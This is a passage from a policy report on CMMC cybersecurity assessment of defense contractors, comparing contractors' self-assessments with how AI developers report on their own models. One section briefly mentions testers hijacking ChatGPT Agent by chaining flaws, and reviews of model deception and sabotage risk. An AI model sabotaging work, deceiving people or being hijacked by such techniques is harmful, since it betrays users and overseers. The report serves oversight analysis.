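Optimism is harder to correct with a guide, because an optimistic company already knows the rule. It counts a planned fix as a finished one, or decides that locks on the doors make up for a missing login control, as one contractor in the 2019 audit did. In an earlier CyberSheath survey, reported by ExecutiveGov, 81 percent of contractors said they complied on the basis of a self-assessment, but 19 percent had vulnerability management tools in place. Some of the 81 percent may have had another way of meeting the requirement to find and fix flaws, but most probably did not.

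The Cyber AB's account of its own assessment suggests why companies may rate their own security too optimistically. The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements. It understood them very well, had help from an outside provider, and knew that DIBCAC would check. It still found that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" that a paid practice assessment and then DIBCAC's assessment supplied. It blames a conflict of interest inside the company, because the staff who run the network also report on it, and their bosses may see any gap they report as a failure on their part. The anecdote suits the Cyber AB's case for certification, but this conflict could plausibly bias reports even if everyone is honest. It would arise in any organization where people assess their own work for their managers.

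An outside assessor helps most here, because the assessor asks for evidence and has no reason to protect the IT department. But the company hires and pays the assessor, who can therefore face some of the same pressure as the staff.

Of the causes of inaccurate self-assessments, outside assessors handle fraud worst. A company willing to lie on a form may also leave a system off the list of what the assessors should examine, or improve its security for the week of their visit and let it lapse afterward. An assessment makes lying more work because the company has to fabricate evidence as well as a score, but the main deterrent is the penalty, with or without an assessor. The size of the error doesn't reveal the motive, since a company whose score is 280 points too high may have lied or may never have read the standard.

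Judging by the reasons contractors gave the auditors, most of the problems in 2019 came from misunderstanding and optimism. That impression is based on only nine companies, and a company committing fraud would have been unlikely to admit it. If the impression is right, it supports outside assessment for companies that hold sensitive information and clear guidance for the rest.

### What self-assessment has going for it

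Self-assessment cuts the estimated cost of certification for a small business by about a third. When the department suspended Phase 2, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Most of the cost remains because the company still has to meet the requirements and document that it does. The difference of about $205,000 is still a lot of money for a machine shop, and the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, argued that a shortage of C3PAOs was pushing up the price of certification.

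The stronger argument for self-assessment is that every contractor can do it this year. The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 contractors that had obtained Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, and it did not expect there to be enough assessors until the end of 2028. Imperfect compliance by all contractors may protect more information than good compliance by a few thousand while the rest wait or leave defense work.

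Self-assessment can also keep up with a changing network. A C3PAO certificate reflects a system's security at one moment, and current rules require a company that significantly changes a certified system to pay for a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB concedes that this discourages companies from improving their security.

For now, the program relies on these advantages, using self-assessment and selected government assessments in place of the certificate. A company's Level 2 status lapses if it fails to make its annual affirmation, according to DoD CIO's *About CMMC* (2026). This arrangement is better than the one the auditors found in 2019 because it has a common score, a named executive who signs, and some chance of a visit from DIBCAC. The department has not said how many visits it makes, so it is unclear whether that chance is large enough to matter.

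Two objections to self-assessment remain even if the visits happen. First, it is unfair to companies that spend money on security, because they compete with companies that only say they did, as Kelly Fletcher, then a deputy CIO at the department, told the panel summarized by PubKGroup. Second, contractors tend not to ask for scrutiny. McKeown said in 2022 that the department had offered contractors free network assessments and other help, and that about 1 percent accepted. McKeown thought a company with an abysmal network would not want word of it to get out.

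### When AI developers report on themselves

Frontier developers report on themselves mainly in their safety frameworks and system cards. Outsiders have found discrepancies in both, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 are quite different from one another.

Some developers published system cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, its version of a system card, weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, an accusation Google denied. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. Similarly, a third of surveyed defense contractors had submitted no score. Catching a missing document doesn't require an assessor, only a deadline and someone with the authority to enforce it.

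Other disputes have been about what a company promised. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classed it as "high" capability in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it did not believe this one could do, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An assessor can correct a contractor that misreads NIST SP 800-171 because the contractor did not write the standard, whereas OpenAI wrote its own rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. An outside auditor could have pointed out the ambiguity before the release but would have had no authority to resolve it.

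The case closest to what the Cyber AB describes involves ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless in practice because other protections would stop an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and published its own account of it. Its engineers knew the system better than CAISI did and had good reason to want it secure, but they still overestimated its security.

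AI has one rough equivalent of a reported score and a verified one, although it concerns mathematics, not safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. When the research group Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it solved about 10 percent. The two runs used different versions of the model, different amounts of computation and different sets of problems, and OpenAI had also published a lower figure, in line with Epoch's, alongside the higher one. A headline score can therefore be more than double what customers would get even if no one lies.

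In other cases, however, developers published bad news or outsiders agreed with them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Later that year, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR criticized parts of the reasoning but accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low. Contractors also disclosed bad news when they reported scores below zero.

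The defense record suggests that when companies assess themselves, their errors will tend to favor them and will come more often from optimism than from deceit. The ChatGPT Agent case fits this pattern. The staff who test a model before its release work for managers who want to release it. This is the same conflict of interest the Cyber AB has, with much more money at stake.

The contractors' record doesn't predict how often AI developers are wrong about themselves, or by how much. Many contractors failed because they were small and had one overworked administrator, while frontier developers employ some of the best security and machine learning people in the world. No one has checked developers the way DIBCAC checked contractors, item by item with access to the systems. Outsiders mostly see released models and published documents, so they find missing reports, loose wording and flaws in products.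 They would not find an evaluation that a company ran badly or didn't run. The few known cases could be most of the problems or a small part of them.

The arguments for self-assessment are much weaker for AI. The Defense Department has to reach some 200,000 companies, while the state AI laws bear mainly on a handful of very large ones. An audit fee that could drive a machine shop out of defense work would hardly matter to a large AI developer. The Cyber AB's objection to government inspection, that it can't be done at scale, also fails when there are so few companies to inspect. But AI lacks a list of requirements like CMMC's 110, written by someone other than the developers, that an inspector could check them against.

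## Writing a standard that assessors can apply

The US government took more than a decade to write a list of security requirements that assessors could check, and AI has no comparable list. The basic requirements in NIST SP 800-171 come from a 2006 standard for federal agencies' own systems, and NIST published the procedures for checking contractors against them in June 2018. CMMC's designers started with a finished standard and mainly had to decide how to score contractors against it.

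### From 110 requirements to 320 checks

One of the 110 requirements is to "control the flow of CUI in accordance with approved authorizations". Two assessors looking at the same network could reasonably disagree about whether a company does that. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2018) breaks each requirement into smaller statements that an assessor can find true or false. For the flow requirement, the company must have defined its policies on where CUI may go, the tools that enforce them, the permitted sources and destinations, and the authorizations for moving it. It must also enforce those authorizations. The requirement to limit access to authorized users has six statements. Three concern whether the company has identified its authorized users, programs and devices, and three concern whether the system keeps everything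 else out.

The 110 requirements have 320 of these statements, called assessment objectives. Assessors check them by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing, which means operating a safeguard and comparing the result with what should happen. According to DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), interviews reveal what staff believe to be true, documents show what the company meant to do, and tests demonstrate what it has done. The guide expects most objectives to need a test. At the machine shop, an assessor might read the list of approved accounts, ask the administrator what happens when a machinist quits, and then try to log in with the account of a machinist who has quit.

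The assessor marks each objective as met, not met or not applicable, and a single unmet objective fails the whole requirement. Draft policies don't count as evidence. But an objective that doesn't apply counts as met, and so does an "enduring exception", such as test equipment that can't be made to comply, if the security plan describes it. A "temporary deficiency" also counts as met if the company has a plan for fixing it and is making progress. The guide's example is encryption software whose patched version has not yet gone through federal validation. Without this allowance, a company could fail its assessment for installing a security update. But the guide sets no time limit on temporary deficiencies, so the assessor has to judge whether the company is really fixing the problem.

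Assessors also choose which methods to use and decide when they have seen enough evidence. Contractors complain about the results. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology staff at universities, told the department that many requirements are open to "widely divergent interpretations". The Cyber AB, which has an interest in defending its assessors' consistency, also asked for fewer "inconsistent conformity interpretations". Neither gave a figure for how often assessors disagree. Splitting the requirements into 320 parts must reduce disagreement, but nobody has shown by how much.

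### From findings to a score

eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* starts every company at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it does not meet. The number of points depends on how much damage the gap could do.

| Points lost | Requirements | Effect of a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could let an attacker exploit the network or steal CUI | Fixing system flaws promptly |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | Giving staff only the access their jobs require |
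| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the company has done | Multifactor authentication; approved encryption |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Marking disks that hold CUI |
| No score | 1 | The assessment cannot be completed | Having a system security plan |

A company that failed every requirement would lose 313 points from the maximum of 110 and end up at −203, the bottom of the scale. MORSE Corp's true score of −142 meant it had lost 252 points.

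Only a company with no unmet requirements gets final status. To get conditional status, a company with gaps must score at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 points, according to the eCFR. Each gap must also be worth only one point, except for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. Six requirements must be met even for conditional status, including escorting visitors, keeping physical access logs and controlling connections to outside systems.

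Suppose the assessors at the machine shop find six unmet requirements.

| Gap | Points lost | Can it wait 180 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the drawings works but lacks federal validation | 3 | Yes, by special exception |
| Multifactor authentication covers only remote and administrator logins | 3 | No, because it costs more than one point |
| Staff have never tested the incident response plan | 1 | Yes |
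| Idle computers don't lock | 1 | Yes |
| Disks holding CUI have no markings | 1 | Yes |
| The shop has no log of who enters | 1 | No, because it is one of the six |

The shop loses 10 points and scores 100, well above the minimum of 88, but gets no certificate because two of its gaps can't be left to fix later. The assessors can look at new evidence until 10 business days after the active assessment ends, provided the C3PAO hasn't delivered its findings report. Perhaps the administrator had shown them an old settings report and everyone now uses multifactor authentication, and a supervisor kept an entry log in a notebook. If the assessors accept the evidence for both, the score rises to 104 and the shop receives conditional status. It then has 180 days to close the other four gaps and have a C3PAO confirm the fixes, or the status expires.

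The total score therefore matters less than which requirements a company misses. A company with 22 minor gaps can get conditional status with exactly 88 points, while one that does everything except fix its system flaws scores 105 and does not qualify. This is sensible, since an attacker can do far more with an unpatched server than with an unmarked disk. It also makes the test hard for ordinary contractors, because two of the three requirements that companies missed most often in DIBCAC's assessments, multifactor authentication and fixing flaws, are ones they cannot put off until after the assessment.

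The same scoring rules apply to self-assessment, but the company also decides for itself whether it has closed its gaps. All Level 2 contractors can now finish the process this way.

### A certificate for one moment

The C3PAO's evidence carefully records a short period. Before the assessment ends, the company runs each evidence file through a hashing algorithm, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The C3PAO uploads the codes to the government's database, and the company keeps the files for six years. If someone later doubts the certificate, an investigator can use the codes to check whether the files are the ones the assessors relied on.

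An assessment can't show what happens the following month. Much of the security the standard requires is repeated work. In its reply to the department, the Cyber AB listed what its own staff have had to keep up since passing: weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans, patch checks and quarterly reviews of who has access. A company could stop all of this the day after its assessment and still hold a valid certificate for three years, as long as a manager kept signing the annual affirmation and DIBCAC didn't visit.

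The rule requiring a complete new assessment after a significant change also relies on the company to judge which changes are significant. DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) gives network expansions and mergers as examples of significant changes. Adding or removing equipment inside the existing boundary, in line with the security plan, does not count, and the annual affirmation can cover it. Because a reassessment costs money, companies have an incentive to call changes minor.

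One of the two remedies the Cyber AB proposed is a "delta" assessment, in which a C3PAO checks only what has changed. The department would have to amend the regulation, under which a company must meet every requirement in a certification assessment. But the program already allows a partial check to close out a conditional certificate, when a C3PAO looks only at the listed gaps. The hard part would be deciding what a change affects. Moving files to a new cloud service could alter who has access, where the logs go and how the company encrypts its data, so an assessor who looked only at the new service could miss a problem elsewhere.

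The other remedy is continuous monitoring. The Cyber AB wants lighter assessment or reporting for companies whose software constantly checks their devices, settings and known vulnerabilities. This would catch an unpatched server or a login control that someone had switched off, but not an unescorted visitor. If only the company sees the results, this is still self-assessment, though with better tools. If a C3PAO sees them, the assurance is stronger, but the C3PAO also gains a new service to sell, so the Cyber AB, as the accreditation body, is not a neutral judge of whether it is worth the price. Delta assessments seem the easier reform, because they remove an incentive to avoid improvements and need no new equipment.

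### Staying on revision 2

CMMC assessors still use the 2018 assessment procedures, although NIST superseded them in May 2024 when it published new ones (NIST, 2024) alongside revision 3 of SP 800-171.

The department deliberately stayed on revision 2. The main contract clause on protecting CUI did not name a particular revision, as Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) explained, so revision 3 would have started to apply to new contracts once NIST finalized it. On May 2, 2024, the department fixed the clause to revision 2. It said it wanted to give companies time to make the transition and itself time to align its "supporting mechanisms", according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* (2024). The scoring system, for example, would have needed aligning, because the regulation assigns a point value to each of revision 2's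 requirements.

Revision 3 also has fewer requirements, 97 instead of 110, but the number of statements an assessor has to check rose from 320 to 422, according to an interview with Ron Ross, one of the standard's main authors, on the website of the compliance firm Summit 7. Ross called revision 3 clearly better, partly because it covers outside service providers, which fills a gap that had troubled defense contractors. An author can be expected to prefer the new edition, but the gap was real. CMMC's regulation had already closed much of it, since assessors must examine the outside services a company uses to meet the requirements, and cloud providers holding CUI must meet a separate federal standard.

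The department's deeper objection was to "organization-defined parameters". These are blanks in a requirement, such as how often to do something, that a government agency can fill in for its own contractors. Mason (2023), in *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, argued on behalf of the CMMC program office that the blanks made the draft "neither a standard nor scalable". A contractor that worked for several agencies could face several versions of the same rule. Ross defended the blanks on the grounds that NIST can't tell every organization how often to back up its data, because their missions differ. Both have a point, and revision 2 isn't very uniform either. It often leaves the number to the company, which is why the Inspector General and the Chief Information Officer's staff disagreed about password length in 2019. The department had already compromised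 on some requirements. Its assessment guide lets companies decide what "periodically" means, as long as the interval is no more than a year. In April 2025 it took a similar approach to revision 3 by publishing its own values for the blanks.

So the department had an answer to its main objection, but it was still enforcing revision 2 in September 2026. Freezing the standard was reasonable in 2024, when the program had not yet begun and assessors had trained on the old edition. But the longer the freeze lasts, the more companies will build systems and buy certificates against an edition that NIST has replaced. Other governments have moved to revision 3. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* adopts the revision 3 procedures with no substantial technical changes.

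### Whether compliance crowds out security

Kirsten Davies, the department's Chief Information Officer, said at a conference on September 9, 2026, that "compliance doesn't equal security." *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that she wanted to replace checks at one point in time with something continuous. She also objected that CMMC was all about data and did nothing to make a manufacturing line resilient.

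The machine shop's mill is an example of what she meant. It is operational technology, which a Level 2 assessor does not test. The shop must list the mill in its inventory, include it in the network diagram and describe how it manages the risks, and the assessor reads the description. An attack that stopped the mill could delay aircraft parts without exposing any drawings. Still, this is a complaint about the program's goal. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep information confidential, so a company can meet it fully and still be easy to shut down.

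The complaint about paperwork is more damaging because it concerns the program's own goal. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reported that universities often spend more on managing and documenting compliance than on the security measures. EDUCAUSE argued that less paperwork would leave more money for reducing risk. The Cyber AB partly agrees. It called revision 2 of the NIST standard "documentation-heavy" and described staff conducting exercises solely to satisfy assessors, including risk assessments written to match the wording of the requirements. It also complained that people had recommended particular phrasing and formats to help it pass. By that account, the assessment itself produces some of the paperwork, which is hard to reconcile with the Cyber AB's claim, in the same document, that CMMC has no third-party assessment bureaucracy and that any frustration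 comes from the NIST standard.

Some of the documentation is necessary. An assessor can't tell whether a system keeps out unauthorized users without a list of the authorized ones, and half of the objectives for that requirement exist to establish the list. The better candidates for cutting are the ones the Cyber AB identified, written policies for controls that an assessor could verify some other way. If a test shows that every login requires a second proof of identity, a policy requiring one adds little.

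The scoring system gives some weight to real protection. The Cyber AB said that multifactor authentication, limits on access, logging and patching had reduced its own risk the most. A company loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication or doesn't fix system flaws, but only one for failing most of the individual requirements on access and logging. However, the only thing a company must have before an assessor can finish is a document, the system security plan.

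Davies acknowledged that assessors had asked how, without them, the department would prove that contractors follow federal policies, and she said the department still had to resolve this. Neither she nor the Cyber AB offered evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, which would settle the argument. Until someone collects that evidence, it is fair to conclude only that a certificate shows a company met a sensible list of requirements on a particular date. This doesn't establish that the company is secure, but it is more assurance than the department had in 2019.

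### What an AI assessor would measure against

CMMC contractors and assessors argue about how to apply a shared list of requirements, but leading AI developers disagree about what to measure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026 over a measure of capability. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction.

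Two assessors who measure perplexity with the same model and the same text should get the same number, which is the consistency NIST wanted when it wrote the 320 objectives. But perplexity may be the wrong measure. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A measure that works well for research can also stop working once companies have a reason to stay under a limit.

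Even a perfect measure would only determine how much protection is needed, as the sensitivity of information does for contractors under CMMC. An assessor would still need a list of what counts as adequate safeguards.

Testing a model also differs from testing a network because models are inconsistent. A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on the next try, or when someone rewords it. The Google study *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) centers on this difference between accuracy on a single try and consistent accuracy. One test of the machine shop's login control is good evidence about the next login, because the same setting governs both, but one good answer from a model is much weaker evidence about its next answer.

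Whether a model's best or worst performance matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. One success in many tries may be enough to worry an assessor checking whether the model can help build a weapon, while one failure is enough when checking whether its safeguards hold. If a safeguard holds in all *n* independent tests, an assessor can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and those tests would provide little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who tried something the testers hadn't thought of.

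AI systems also change quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ChatGPT Agent that July and GPT-5.3-Codex the following February. A three-year certificate issued with o3 would run until April 2028.

CMMC's rules for changed systems would work badly for AI developers, who release new models often. If each new model counted as a significant change, a developer would need a complete assessment several times a year. If it counted as routine, the certificate would soon cover models that few customers used. A delta assessment wouldn't solve the problem either, because an assessor can tell which parts of a network a new server affects but not which of a model's behaviors more training has left unchanged. It makes more sense to assess the company and the model separately. An assessment of how a company protects its models could stay valid for a year or more, with updates, while an assessment of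 a model's abilities should apply only to that version.

### What an assessor can check now

As a rough test drawn from CMMC's record, a question is ready for certification if competent assessors would usually reach the same answer from the same evidence.

| Question | What the assessor would check against | Ready for a met or not met finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer protect its models from theft? | A list of security requirements like CMMC's, with stricter ones added | Mostly |
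| Did it follow its own safety procedures? | The developer's published framework | Yes, where the wording is precise |
| Does a model have a particular dangerous ability? | Tests that experts design for that ability | Only if the answer is yes |
| Will its safeguards and good behavior hold in everyday use? | No agreed standard | No |

Security is the easiest place to start. An assessor can check who has access to the files that make up a model, whether they log in with more than a password, and whether anyone reviews the logs. NIST did not write SP 800-171 for companies whose most valuable files are targets for the best-funded hackers in the world, so its requirements would not be enough, but extending them would be much easier than writing a new list.

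Company procedures can also be checked, and many of the claims are more specific than "we take safety seriously". If a developer states that it can halt a training run within a minute, an assessor can order a halt and time it. Vague commitments are the problem, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex showed. NIST's method could turn a promise to add safeguards when a model reaches "high" capability into four objectives: the company has defined "high", named the person who decides, tested the model before release, and had the safeguards working on the release date. A watchdog and a company could still disagree about whether the definition was good, but they would no longer be arguing about what the company had promised.

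This approach would repeat CMMC's paperwork problem. Procedures are easier to check than models, so assessors would tend to spend their time on procedures, and developers would learn to write documents that pass. A standard for AI should require a test wherever one is possible, and should not accept good documentation in place of test results.

For the remaining questions, a simple verdict would be misleading. An assessor who has looked for a dangerous ability and not found it can honestly report which versions of the model it tested, how long it tried, what access it had and what it found. This is less convenient than a certificate, and a purchasing officer may not know how to use it. But "met" has a clear meaning in CMMC because people spent years deciding what counts as not met, and that work has barely begun for the behavior of AI models.

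## Accrediting assessors and checking their independence

A finding that a contractor has met a security requirement is useful to the Defense Department only if the firm that made it is competent and has no stake in the result. The department gave most of the work of checking firms' competence and independence to a single nonprofit, now called the Cyber AB. The department's Inspector General later found that the department was doing little to check the nonprofit.

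### An accreditor that lives on fees

The department went outside its own staff because at least 220,966 contractors and subcontractors would eventually need certification. That estimate appeared in its September 2020 rule, according to Nextgov's *Defense Department Certification Body Could Itself Conduct Audits Under Interim Rule* (2020). A group of volunteers had incorporated the CMMC Accreditation Body in January 2020. GAO reports that the body worked under a memorandum of understanding from March 2020. It took the name Cyber AB in 2022.

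Washington Headquarters Services (2020), a Pentagon agency, then issued a formal contract on November 25, 2020, with a listed price of $0.00. The contract made the nonprofit the program's exclusive accreditor for three years, with options to extend to November 2030.

The government does not pay the Cyber AB, so it depends on fees from the people and firms it approves. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Accreditation Body*, show revenue of $5.06 million in 2024, about 95 percent from fees for its services and the rest from investments. It had lost money in the two previous years. A firm pays $6,000 to apply to become a C3PAO and another $15,000 for authorization, according to The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization*. Consultants have paid as well. In the program's early days, they could become "registered practitioners" by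 taking a basic online course and signing a code of conduct. This let them advertise with the CMMC logo but not assess anyone.

At those prices, the 92 C3PAOs authorized by December 2025 would have paid about $1.9 million in one-time fees. The Cyber AB took in almost $20 million from 2020 to 2024, so most of its income must come from renewals and from individual assessors, consultants and trainers. One C3PAO's $21,000 is less than half a percent of a year's revenue, so the Cyber AB has little financial reason to protect a bad one. It has a much stronger financial reason to want the program to be large and compulsory.

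### The sponsorship dispute

In September 2020 the board tried to raise money through a "Partner Program", which it dropped after a few days. Its website offered companies five tiers of sponsorship, from Bronze at $5,000 to Diamond at $500,000. In return, the board would promote each sponsor as a "recognized leader in cybersecurity", according to FedScoop's *CMMC board offers questionable ‘partner program,’ but quickly backtracks*. The three Diamond places alone would have brought in $1.5 million, about half of what the body earned that year. The likely buyers included firms that the board would soon have to approve or reject as assessors.

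The board took the page down after an outcry. Two people familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the full board had not been consulted. Katie Arrington, who then led CMMC, wrote that the department could not condone sponsorships for the nonprofit, and a spokeswoman said the department had not known of the plan. Robert Metzger, a lawyer who follows the program, told FedScoop he did not suspect fraud but thought the board's members lacked experience.

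The chairman, Ty Schieber, and the communications head, Mark Berman, left within weeks. FedScoop's *CMMC board ousts chairman and other top member* reported that the board had voted them off, but the department said they had left voluntarily. The sponsorships were probably not the only cause. Contract talks with the department had dragged on, and a board member had tried to force a vote against Schieber in July. Schieber had also donated to Arrington's 2018 campaign for Congress, though both denied that the donation had any influence.

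The contract signed that November required the accreditor to send the department any plan for raising revenue, and to wait for an acknowledgment and guidance before carrying it out. The accreditor also had to write a conflict-of-interest plan covering its own board, C3PAOs, assessors and trainers, and to forbid anyone from selling both consulting and assessment to the same contractor. The department and the accreditor had been negotiating for months, so some of these terms may be older than the scandal.

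They did not settle everything. Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that some board members still owned consulting firms in April 2021. The tax filings show that five directors left on March 31, 2021, without giving reasons, and that the organization began paying executives that year. It now has a full-time staff under an unpaid board. This arrangement took more than a year to reach, and it is better than a board of volunteers with businesses in the same market.

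### Twelve steps to becoming an assessor

Candidate firms must complete 12 requirements before they can assess contractors. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined whether firms had done so. The auditors randomly selected 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023 and read their application files. They also watched DIBCAC assess three candidates.

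| Requirement | Who checks it | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Application, application fee and activation fee | Cyber AB | Done |
| Company background check, including finances | Cyber AB | Done |
| Review of foreign ownership or influence | Cyber AB | Done |
| Interview about the business and its readiness | Cyber AB | Done |
| Signed agreement and code of professional conduct | Cyber AB | Missing for 2 of 11 |
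| Proof of insurance | Cyber AB | Done |
| Approved process for handling appeals | Cyber AB | Done |
| A certified assessor and a certified quality control lead | Cyber AB | Inadequate check for all 11 |
| Second background check, on people tied to the company | CMMC program office | Done |
| Assessment against the 110 requirements | DIBCAC | Done, but the auditors disputed two of the three passes they watched |

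The DIBCAC assessment is the hardest step because a candidate must meet every requirement, with no option to close gaps later. One candidate, assessed in December 2022, failed 23 of the 110 requirements. Candidates are supposed to confirm that they meet all of them before DIBCAC comes, according to The Cyber AB's *Frequently asked questions*. If this one did, it badly misjudged its own security while seeking to assess other companies.

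### What the Inspector General found

The Cyber AB's chief executive told the auditors that the two firms' missing agreements could have been lost when the organization changed computer systems in June 2022. It had since shut down the old system and could not search it. But the Cyber AB's power to remove a firm for misconduct comes from the agreement, so it could not enforce that power without a signed copy.

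The Cyber AB had not verified that the quality control leads at four firms were certified. These leads review the assessors' conduct and the accuracy of their work. The Cyber AB had not strictly enforced the requirement because it did not believe the job needed technical skills. The program office said it had explained the requirement orally, but nobody had put it in writing.

The check on whether key staff worked for the firm was the weakest. Where a firm had an assessor or quality lead under contract, the Cyber AB read the contract, which the auditors accepted. For the seven assessors and ten quality leads described as employees, it asked for a business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose account nobody had deleted would have passed, as would a current employee with a different job. All 11 firms had at least one key person whom the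 Cyber AB checked only this way.

The auditors also disagreed with DIBCAC about a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One candidate had set no period, but DIBCAC passed it because it had only two employees. Another had a 90-day limit for individual accounts but none for shared accounts, which DIBCAC considered forbidden anyway. The auditors concluded that both firms should have failed.

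These three assessments are among the few occasions when two teams have judged the same evidence. The teams agreed on 328 of 330 findings, although the auditors were sitting in on DIBCAC's work and so were not a fully independent second opinion. A single unmet requirement fails a candidate, so the two disagreements would have reversed the result for two of the three firms. Pass or fail verdicts can therefore be unreliable even when assessors agree on almost every requirement.

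The auditors never examined a C3PAO's assessment of a contractor, so the audit did not show that any C3PAO was incompetent. Some of the failures were clerical. But the checks involved were simple, and the accreditor would have to make much harder judgments later.

The Inspector General blamed the Defense Department because its Chief Information Officer had no process for verifying that firms met all 12 requirements. The program office received the Cyber AB's authorization records but did not review them for accuracy. Officials planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies.

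The department said that it partly agreed with all ten recommendations, but its answers to five of them did not satisfy the auditors.

| Recommendation | The department's answer | Status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a quality check on the whole authorization process | The international standard and existing contract oversight cover this | Unresolved |
| Obtain every C3PAO's signed agreement and code, or revoke its authorization | The Cyber AB now has them all | Agreed, awaiting proof |
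| Write a certification requirement for quality leads | Unnecessary, because the new regulation requires a certified assessor to do the job | Closed |
| Check that existing quality leads are certified | Will do so when reauthorizing every C3PAO | Agreed, awaiting proof |
| Confirm key staff from employment records | The department can't require permanent employment | Unresolved |
| Do the same for firms already authorized | Same answer | Unresolved |
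| Recheck all the requirements at reauthorization | Will document this in the Cyber AB's contract | Agreed, awaiting proof |
| Make C3PAOs report changes in their status at once | Will change the contract | Agreed, awaiting proof |
| Clarify the inactive-accounts requirement in the assessment guides | Existing guidance is clear | Unresolved |
| Retest that requirement at every authorized C3PAO | Will review 25 percent of the past two years' assessments | Unresolved |

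The department's answer about employment records missed the point. The auditors had asked it to make the Cyber AB check whether the people on the form worked for the C3PAOs, not to make C3PAOs hire people permanently. The department had a stronger case on shared accounts. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded that the two-person firm should have failed, but said the other firm had nothing to disable because its cloud service did not allow shared accounts. The auditors replied that nobody had given them proof.

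### Who checks the accreditor

International standards are meant to provide the supervision that the department did not. Other accreditation bodies evaluate the Cyber AB against ISO/IEC 17011, which covers competence, consistency and impartiality. The Cyber AB accredits C3PAOs against ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, which C3PAOs must meet within 27 months of authorization. ISO/IEC 17024 covers the organization that certifies individual assessors.

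The Cyber AB, at the top of this structure, has never met ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. Its 2020 contract gave it until October 31, 2022, to comply, and the deadline later moved to April 30, 2023. In September 2023 someone complained to the Inspector General's hotline that the Cyber AB had missed it. Two months later the department changed the contract to allow 24 months from the start of the revised program, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. The Inspector General then found the Cyber AB compliant with the new deadline.

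The department had some excuse, since it had redesigned the program in between and few contractors needed assessors yet. But it justified not checking the Cyber AB's files by citing a standard the Cyber AB did not have to meet for another two years. The Cyber AB planned to finish meeting the standard by September 2026. On an undated page of its website, *General Accreditation*, it says it is still pursuing recognition. Until it complies fully, it authorizes C3PAOs under the department's own requirements instead of accrediting them.

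Another hotline complaint concerned appeals. The candidate that failed 23 requirements asked to appeal in March 2023 and learned that DIBCAC, the government's own team, had no formal appeals procedure. DIBCAC improvised a process and upheld the result in April because the firm had sent a list of objections without supporting documents. DIBCAC adopted a written procedure that November. The auditors found no evidence for a third complaint, that DIBCAC had made a candidate download restricted documents.

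Contractors appeal first to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB, so their appeals stay within the industry. Under eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the C3PAO's quality reviewer manages the first stage, and either side can request the second. While the rule was still a draft, the Cyber AB itself suggested involving the department in appeals, Inside Defense reported in February 2024. The final regulation kept the Cyber AB as the last stage of appeal, although the program office may review its decisions and investigate alleged conflicts of interest.

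Appeals also correct only unfair failures, because a contractor that passes when it should have failed won't complain, and neither will the C3PAO it paid. Only the quality reviewer, a whistleblower or a DIBCAC visit is likely to catch an undeserved certificate.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

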